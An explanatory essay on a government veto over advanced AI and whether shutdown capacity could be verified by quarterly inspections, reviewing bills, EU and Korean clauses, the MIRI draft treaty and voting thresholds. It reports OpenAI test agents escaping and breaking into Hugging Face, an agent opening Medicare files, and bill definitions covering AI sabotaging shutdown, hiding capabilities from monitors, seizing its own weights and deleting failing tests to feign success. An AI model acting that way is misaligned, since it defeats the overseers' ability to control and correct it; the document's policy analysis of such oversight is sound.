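# A human veto over advanced AI, and whether it could be physically verified every three months

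## What a veto over AI is, and what checking it would mean

A veto over artificial intelligence (AI) is a standing power to stop an AI activity, such as training or running a system, or to refuse it before it begins. The operator, meaning the company or state body that runs the AI system or the data centre, cannot overrule the veto. Whoever holds it is outside the operator's organisation. Most of the vetoes under discussion would belong to governments, but an international body could hold one, and in principle so could the public, through a vote or an assembly.

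Interest in a veto comes from worry that advanced AI could go badly wrong. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, name four dangers: AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended, people using AI for catastrophic attacks, wars set off by an AI race, and an extreme concentration of power. They argue that governments must build the ability to halt dangerous AI work before they need to use it.

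A veto that nobody uses for years may stop working without anyone noticing. A circuit breaker can seize, an emergency contact can leave the company, or the operator can move its computing to another site. A physical check every three months is meant to catch such failures by sending inspectors to the equipment to find out whether a stop would still work.

### Pauses, licences, oversight and switches

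A pause is a temporary halt by agreement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that companies coordinate the pace at which they develop more capable systems, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) criticizes such proposals for addressing the pace of development while leaving open how anyone would halt a system already in operation. A government could use a veto to impose a pause, but a pause that any party can end gives nobody a veto.

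A licence is permission given in advance, so an authority that can refuse one can veto the start of an activity. Whether it can also veto the activity once it is under way depends on whether it can withdraw the licence, and on what happens to the machines when it does. Some engineers propose chips that would stop working once a signed permission expires.

Human oversight means that a person continuously supervises a system and can step in. The European Union's AI Act requires that this person be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez reads the Act as requiring the company that supplies the system to build the button and the company that uses it to arrange supervision, but finds no rule on who may order a halt or on what evidence. A stop can also work without a supervisor. Some certified flight-control systems, for example, already override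 the pilot.

That leaves the kill switch, the popular name for any technical means of shutting an AI system down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines it as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Companies already sell such tools, including Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce business. A customer can use it to halt a single request, a session, an AI agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to act. This may be useful to the customer, but it gives the public no say.

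Perez argues that talk of kill switches misdescribes the problem, because stopping is a legal and institutional practice rather than a device. It has rules about who acts, on what grounds, and who is accountable for a stop that fails or should not have been ordered. His plainest example is from February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though Perez gives no indication that it was faulty. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

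Perez divides the practice of stopping into four questions: what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. These are easy to answer for an escalator, because the danger is visible, the stop button is marked, and anyone may press it. For an AI system that runs in several places at once, all four answers are open to dispute.

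### Three borderline cases

If a company that operates a model also decides whether to shut it down, there is no veto, however good its switch is. The same switch can serve a veto if someone else makes that decision. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic operated the controls, but it was acting on the government's order. A company that builds on another firm's model has even less control because, as the commentator Alex Goryachev notes, it can shut down only its own integration.

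A regulator that can only fine does not have a veto either, because the operator can pay and continue. A large enough fine may in practice stop any company, but that depends on how the company weighs the fine against what it expects to gain, and one that expects an enormous gain from finishing its model is harder to deter. According to Goryachev, the powers that the European Commission's AI Office has held since August 2026 include requesting that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. If the company cannot refuse, the Office has a veto over offering the model in the EU, but not over running a copy in Texas. A claim to hold a veto is therefore incomplete until the claimant states what the veto covers.

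The hardest case is a state that can cut a data centre's power but has no legal right to. Cutting the power would still shut down the machines, and a frightened enough government might do it without legal authority. But this ability falls short of a veto as defined above, because the operator can go to court and have the power restored, and because officials or grid engineers may refuse an unlawful order when even a few minutes' delay matters. An inspector could not certify this ability either, because there are no legal terms to check it against.

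Campaigners say that Britain is in roughly this position. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, as saying that the country is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug". Some members of Parliament proposed creating the missing right. The government refused in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The government argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little while the same model remained available elsewhere. That seems right about access to a foreign service, but the argument is much weaker for a system physically running in a British data centre.

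### What a stop acts on

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the infrastructure that keeps them running. The law firm Gowling WLG, writing about British legislation, says this infrastructure includes power supply, cooling and environmental controls. The computers that matter here contain AI chips, processors specialised for training or running large AI models.

A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Cutting the power stops the computation but doesn't erase the file, so the operator can start the model again when the power returns. Stopping the model at one site also doesn't affect copies at other sites.

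Making a model (training) takes vastly more computation than running it (inference), and a rough engineering rule shows why. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Producing a token of output takes about two operations per weight. Suppose, in round numbers chosen only for illustration, that a model has a trillion weights and that its developer trains it on ten trillion tokens:

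6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 4,750 years to do this. A company that wants the model in ninety days needs some 19,000 such chips working together. To run one copy afterwards, it needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory, which is thirteen at one byte per weight and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip. Serving millions of customers again takes a great many chips, but the company can spread them over as many sites as it likes.

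Stopping training means halting work at a few very large, conspicuous installations, while stopping inference may require finding a single cabinet of computers. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities. They add a third for restricting post-training, the further training that adapts a model after its main training. They note that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to concentrate on inference. They consider a shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the AI system is confined to data centres, but are unsure it is feasible at all if the system has spread widely across personal computers.

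### Three claims that a check could confirm

Feldgoise and colleagues include how to verify a shutdown among the questions an official should settle when ordering one. The answer depends on the claim being checked, because evidence for one claim can be almost no use for another. An inspector at a data centre might be checking that the means of stopping exists, that it works when someone uses it, or that the operator is obeying an order to stop.

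To confirm that the means of shutdown exists, the inspector examines the breakers, the wiring plans and the secure line on which an order would arrive, counts the chips in the building, and checks whether the breakers cover all of them. Barnett and colleagues give periodic data-centre inspections their top grade for readiness, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. They are referring to audits of chip inventories. An inventory is necessary because nobody can shut down hardware without knowing where it is, but it doesn't show whether the breakers will open. A breaker that won't open is a hidden failure, meaning one that is discovered only when somebody tests the device or needs it.

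Only a witnessed test, in which inspectors watch and measure a real shutdown of some equipment, provides evidence that the means of stopping works. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines verification as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification. Verifying a shutdown therefore requires a specification of which machines must stop, within how many minutes, and for how long. The paper distinguishes verification from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the need. If the specification allows ten minutes but the danger allows only two, a data centre could pass verification and still stop too late. The result of a test also depends on its conditions. Shutting down one hall on a morning announced weeks ahead is good evidence that the hall's breakers work, but rather poor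 evidence of how the night shift would perform.

A visit on one day cannot establish that an operator is continuing to obey an order to stop. The inspector needs a continuing record, such as of electricity use or network traffic, and some reason to think that the operator has not moved the work elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, provides for official verification only of this compliance, after an order has been issued. Arms control offers a partial precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The precedent is only partial because a destroyed factory tends to stay destroyed, while an intact data centre can resume work when someone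 restores the power.

### No published scheme does both

No published scheme appears to combine a society-wide veto with quarterly physical checks that the veto still works, though several include parts of this. The closest is *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), a British proposal that had cross-party support but that the government turned down. It would allow regulations that give a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems it uses or deploys, in an emergency that poses a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, and the regulations would have to require "regular emergency exercises" to ensure that an operator can receive such an order safely and carry it out.

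The text provides for a veto and exercises to rehearse it, but it sets no interval for the exercises and does not mention outside inspectors, so an operator might rehearse on its own and report that all went well. The only fixed interval in the text is six months, which applies to a report to Parliament on the causes of AI emergencies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a later clause, tabled by the government in October, that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

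Inspections have been easier to propose than a veto. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-site inspection as deployable now but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Ansari also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI. Its top level, which its proposers do not think is feasible yet, adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception. In their assessments of inspections, neither Ansari nor Barnett and colleagues derive an interval between inspections, whether three months or any other length.

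### The argument in five premises

The argument for relying on a veto verified every quarter has five premises. Perez's four questions mainly concern the first three, and the last two come from inspection practice.

1. Authority: someone other than the operator holds a standing power to order a stop, and the operator cannot overrule the order.
2. Timeliness: the holder of that power learns of the danger, decides, and gets the order through before the harm is done or the weights have spread.
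3. Physical effect: the order, once it arrives, halts the activity on all the hardware where it is running.
4. Outside confirmation: inspectors can establish, without relying on the operator's word, that the means of stopping is in place and works.
5. Validity until the next check: what the inspectors confirmed remains true for the following 91 days or so.

If all five premises hold, people outside the operator can stop the activity on any day of the quarter and have good grounds for believing that they can. The argument depends on every premise. If each had, for illustration, a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

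Authority, timeliness and physical effect make the veto real, while outside confirmation and continued validity let outsiders know that it is real. During an emergency, a real veto would be enough even if nobody outside knew about it. Outsiders need to know beforehand, however, because faults must be found before they can be repaired, and because a government that accepts limits on its own AI work will want to see that its rivals could be stopped too.

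## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

No US law written for AI gives anyone outside the operators a standing power to order a stop. Perez found in October 2026 that Congress had enacted no such power, and that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not let an official interrupt a running system. The executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed in June leaves open who may halt a deployment and expressly withholds authority for mandatory approval before release. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, it used an export-control directive. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, which makes that power a poor candidate for a standing veto. The first premise therefore depends on proposals, which differ considerably in who would give the order and what that person would need to know.

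### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed federal text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It covers a company only if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A start-up that has spent a billion dollars on training and sold nothing would escape. On a literal reading, an established company's unreleased model might escape too, because the company neither offers that model to anyone nor earns money from it. This gap matters because in July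 2026 OpenAI models, one of them still unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could perhaps close the gap by rule, since the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

The bill would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The list does not mention training. An emergency order might still cover a training run, because the Secretary could order any action proportionate to the incident, but the company would have no explicit duty to prepare for such an order.

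The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Before ordering anything, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
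- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorisation.

An official can count deaths and dollars only after the harm has occurred. Loss of control can be detected earlier, but its definition is too broad. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that it can report success, because the agent pursued a goal nobody intended. The evidence of what a system was pursuing is also mostly in the company's own logs, and the bill gives the company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

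The definition excludes events during structured testing. Anadolu Agency pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began in an evaluation and so would not necessarily have met the definition. The exclusion is sensible for tests that stay inside the laboratory, since companies should be free to look for dangerous behaviour without risking a shutdown, but it is much harder to defend once a test affects someone else's servers.

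In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider measures milder than a shutdown, such as slowing the rate at which a model answers, cutting its computing power or disabling one capability. The company might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. These steps would partly address the concern, raised in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services built on it. The milder measures also require less evidence, so an official can justify halving a model's speed on suspicions too weak to justify turning it off.

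The company would carry out the order. Anadolu Agency notes that Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers and no shutdown switch of its own. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

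A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill has no rule on whether that court may suspend the order while it considers the case, and it sets no date or condition on which an order lapses. This is still a veto in the sense used here because the operator could not overrule the Secretary, though a court might.

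It is less certain whether a rich operator would obey. The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, both after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The larger fine would ruin a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, but a company with $50 billion in revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the fine as a running cost. The Attorney General could also sue for "appropriate relief", which presumably includes a court order to comply. For the largest companies, that threat probably matters more than the fines.

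Under a clause near the end of the bill, a technical defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The bill schedules no tests of the shutdown capability before an emergency, quarterly or otherwise, so a company that never looks for a defect may discover it on the day a shutdown order arrives and still have 30 days to fix it without penalty. The public might not hear of the defect, because freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit under the bill.

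The bill was still in committee at the end of August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's tracker entry *AI Kill Switch Act*. Earlier that month, in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued that Congress should pass the bill before the end of the year because advanced models were already breaking into other companies without authorisation.

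### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said that the companies, rather than the federal government, would decide when to use it. The bill would therefore impose a safety requirement but give the public no veto. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but Kennedy refused, saying another study would cause further delay. Kennedy can still pursue the bill through the ordinary process.

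A House bill, the Frontier Act, would go further than either. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four other cosponsors. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill explicitly covers development, and the Secretary could act before an incident occurred. That would be a harder judgement, because it would rest on a forecast. The bill would also create an under secretary for AI security who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and their findings might supply some of the evidence.

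### California's recommendations

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". But on 18 September 2026 he ordered two state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Its four outside advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University.

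The report proposes that state officials be able to halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu's account, adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. The House bill mostly lacks these limits.

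The developer remains first responsible for containing a fault. The state would step in when the company cannot or will not act, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Its order would stay in force during a court appeal, although the company could ask for a temporary injunction. Those two provisions are consistent if the order takes effect immediately and only a judge can lift it early. For a fast-moving emergency, this is about as strong as a veto can be in a country with independent courts. A judge with no technical staff may also hesitate to lift an order that officials say is preventing a catastrophe.

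California would also give its officials more evidence. The report would cut the deadline for reporting serious safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours where catastrophe is imminent. Licensed auditors would continuously assess the largest developers' models and pass unredacted findings to the state, though their independence is open to question. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, a process that Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) calls recursive self-improvement.

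The recommendation closest to a recurring physical check concerns shutdown procedures. Companies would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test these procedures periodically to make sure that an advanced model could neither resist the shutdown nor copy parts of itself to other servers. Al Bayan gives no interval for the tests, so "periodically" could mean every three months or every three years. The British amendment NC12 provided for regular exercises but named no outside tester, whereas California would supply one.

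The report acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable a model running on independent outside servers, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. None of it is binding yet. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

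### Stop clauses in force elsewhere

Europe and Korea already have laws with stop clauses. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the source of the "stop button" wording, requires that the button or a similar procedure halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". That phrase is useful because stopping can do damage. For example, an AI agent stopped halfway through a transfer between two accounts may leave the money in neither. But Perez observes that legal instruments rarely specify what a safe state is or how to handle a system that resists. The clause also gives outsiders no veto, because the company using the system arranges the supervision.

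Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. A whole service is closer to what a government would want to stop in a crisis than a single system with a supervisor beside it. But Perez applies his criticism of kill-switch talk to the Korean clause too.

Such clauses are also rare. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate an interruption, what the operator must preserve, or when operation may resume. The number that give an outsider a veto may well be lower, since a law can require a company to install a stop button but let the company decide when to press it.

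Perez proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at every site where it can be halted. The proposal also includes emergency authority to order an interruption at the infrastructure layer, so that an official could turn to whoever runs the underlying computing if the developer refuses or has lost control. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop must rest. Without that right, an official deciding whether to order a stop could have only the operator's account to rely on.

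### A veto between states

A national veto can stop only the developers within that nation's reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

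MIRI proposes a coalition under an Executive Council, with the United States and China as the council's first members. The council could later admit other states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification, but the two leading states would also run their own verification because neither would trust the other's word. MIRI keeps the council small so that few parties have to agree to change the rules. Most of the world would therefore be subject to a veto it did not hold. MIRI expects other states to join once they understand the risks better, and it also proposes inducements, such as access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions for states that refuse to join.

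Unlike the American bills, the draft agreement doesn't require anyone to detect an emergency, because refusal is the default. It forbids any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ require approval and monitoring by the coalition, and smaller runs require neither. Training the trillion-weight model in the earlier illustration would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, sixty times the upper limit. Officials can estimate computation from the chips used and how long they run, which is far easier than establishing what goal a system is pursuing.

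The limit is crude, however. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that better algorithms get more capability from the same computation each year. The limit is also low enough to forbid training new models on the scale of some existing ones, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Even if it did, a council of two governments would need a rule for emergency stops. If a stop required both votes, each government could shield its own companies, but if one vote were enough, each could halt the other's work with or without good reason.

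### How many keyholders should have to agree

A small calculation shows what is at stake in that choice. Suppose that five keyholders examine the evidence about an incident and vote on whether to stop the system. When the emergency is real, each recognises it with probability 0.8. When it is not, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. If a stop requires k votes, its probability is

P(stop) = Σ C(5, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 5,

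where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of five, and p is 0.8 in a real emergency and 0.05 otherwise. If any one keyholder may stop the system, a real emergency goes unanswered only when all five miss it, which has probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23.

| Votes needed | Real emergencies missed | False stops, per harmless incident |
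|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | about 1 in 3 million |

Requiring unanimity is close to useless in an emergency, since the keyholders would fail to order a stop two times out of three. If any one keyholder could order a stop, and they examined 99 harmless incidents for every real emergency, they would order about 22 false stops for each justified one. It is hard to believe that any government would tolerate this for long. If three votes were needed, only about one stop in nine would be a mistake.

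The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to stop a harmless system. On the same assumptions, requiring two votes minimizes expected harm if a missed emergency is between roughly 41 and 3,150 times as bad as a false stop. Three votes are better below that range, at least until the two errors are about equally bad, and one vote is better above it. Anyone who thinks human survival is at stake will easily put the ratio above the range, though they should also count the risk that repeated false stops lead a legislature to abolish the veto.

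The House bill lets one official, the Secretary, order a stop. A Secretary with these abilities, acting alone, would miss 20 per cent of real emergencies and wrongly stop 5 per cent of harmless systems. The duty to consult two colleagues improves on this only if they notice different things. If California and the federal government each acquired a veto over the same company, either could stop it.

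These figures assume that the keyholders make mistakes independently, which they probably would not in practice. Five officials who read the same briefing from the operator can all be misled by it. Suppose that the evidence misleads all five in one real emergency out of ten, and that in the other nine each keyholder recognises the danger with probability 0.89, which keeps the individual average at 0.8. The one-vote rule then misses 10 per cent of real emergencies instead of 0.03 per cent, and the three-vote rule misses 11 per cent. Most of the advantage of having five keyholders disappears, and separate sources of evidence would do more to restore it than another fifty keyholders. A forged log or a public panic can also lead all the keyholders to raise a false alarm at once.

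The calculation also assumes that keyholders vote on what they believe. A government that gains when a rival's leading company stops work may often vote for a stop when there is no emergency, in which case 0.05 is much too low an estimate of its false-alarm rate.

### Objections to a government veto

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, also worries first about misuse. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandatory kill switch over an information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and sees a conflict with the First Amendment. The article describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" that failed partly because concentrating control in the government could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

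The House bill contains some protections. An order has to be proportionate, Congress receives a report on each one, and the company can go to court. But the Secretary who gave the order is also the first to review it, and the order has no expiry date. California's duty to rescind is an improvement on this. After the June directive, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the standard is reasonable, and the directive did not meet it.

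*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) makes the sharpest complaint about vague triggers, arguing that it is dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The first objection seems overstated for the House bill, which names the Secretary. The other two have force, because the bill does not address training and defines loss of control broadly enough to cover an ordinary software fault. Rand Paul objected to the scope of Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's revenue threshold would exclude an ordinary medical practice, though it might not exclude a very large supplier of such software.

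Thierer also predicts that companies would meet the government's requirements and stop there, treating them as a "false baseline of safety" instead of competing to be safer. This is a serious objection to a bill that requires a shutdown capability but schedules no test of it. It is a much weaker objection to a rule with demanding independent tests, so it supports verification more than it counts against the veto.

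As an example of lost innovation, Thierer cites the American drone industry, which he says fell behind China's under years of approvals and paperwork. He adds that American law does not govern Chinese systems. MIRI agrees and concludes that the veto must be international. The drone comparison is weaker, because those approvals applied before anyone could fly, while an emergency power burdens a company little until somebody uses it. The burden would come mostly from the risk of a wrongful order and the engineering needed to comply, and the bill limits both to companies with very large revenues. Moran says that AI will keep advancing "and it should", and describes the bill as stewardship, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

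The bill's timing gives its sponsors an easy answer to the charge, also made in Reason, that it is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) dates the posted draft to 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. In any case, Lieu's main argument is the general one that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, adds that no current law guarantees that a company can shut down its own model.

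President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", Jefferson Public Radio reports, and the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His suspicion of the companies' motives may be fair, but it does not bear on whether a system could escape control. His views matter for the AI Kill Switch Act because the bill would let only one member of the president's cabinet order a stop. A Secretary who shares the president's view would recognise real emergencies far less often than the 0.8 assumed in the calculation.

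## How stops come too late, reach too little or are never ordered

A government can hold an undisputed power to stop an AI system and still use it too late. Counting from the moment the dangerous activity begins, a stop is timely only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time to serious harm

The time to notice ends when the holder of the veto learns of the danger, which may be long after an engineer at the company does. The time to carry out ends when the machines stop, which may be some time after the order arrives. Serious harm here includes anything that a later stop can't reverse, such as a copy of the weights reaching a server that nobody can find.

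Averages make the condition look easier to meet than it is. Suppose serious harm comes after ten hours on average, with the same chance of striking in each minute until it does, and that noticing the problem, deciding on a stop and carrying it out take two hours in total. The probability that the harm comes first is 1 − e^(−2/10), or about 18 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the keyholder and the operator would have to complete all three steps in about six minutes.

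Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar worry as a gap between what AI systems can do and the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to monitor and interrupt them. They concede that there is no agreed measure of either and that a widening gap does not by itself prove control inadequate. Delays are easier to measure, because after an incident an investigator with the logs can establish which of the three steps took too long.

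### Where the time went in 2026

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that a developer can carry out an order quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The Commerce Department issued its directive on 12 June. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, a figure from an Axios headline that Perez cites.

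Outsiders cannot judge whether this was fast enough, because the government pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding that would let them estimate the time to harm. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models offered comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the stop reached too little, because the capability remained available elsewhere, and also too much, because it cut off all of the company's customers. After training a classifier that blocked the bypass, Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

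That June the government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, but didn't order it to. OpenAI agreed under protest and released the model in July. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements, so a company more determined to release its model could presumably have refused.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents under test had taken part. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it had no control over the agents and could not have prevented them from attacking another target.

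In August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, published a letter asking OpenAI when the test began and asking it to release its logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up from the Office of Rep. Casar, he writes that agents first breached OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. He says the evaluations continued both times. If so, the failure lay mostly in OpenAI's decision to continue after the first warning in June.

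Warnings are easy to explain away. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure, and the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The pressure came from a toxic gas, which killed four workers.

The longest delay in noticing was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent reportedly opened Medicare files on 18 June and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Even if Australia had held a veto over the agent and a switch that worked instantly, it would have had no reason to use either for almost a full quarter.

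Legal reporting deadlines are shorter than that but still much longer than a 90-minute takedown. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The EU AI Act allows between two and fifteen days, depending on the incident. Perez adds that neither New York's statute nor California's current one specifies what officials should do with the reports they receive.

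### Thirty minutes to judge an alert

*The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its alert procedure in a letter to 31 members of Congress dated 2 September. According to The Next Web (2026), automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to show that nothing is wrong. If they can't, they pause whatever set off the alert. OpenAI also told the lawmakers that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, in which a system's behaviour departs badly from what its developers intended.

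The procedure sensibly requires the engineers to pause the activity when they are unsure. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book applied the same principle. A driver whose train set off a warning detonator on the rail had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

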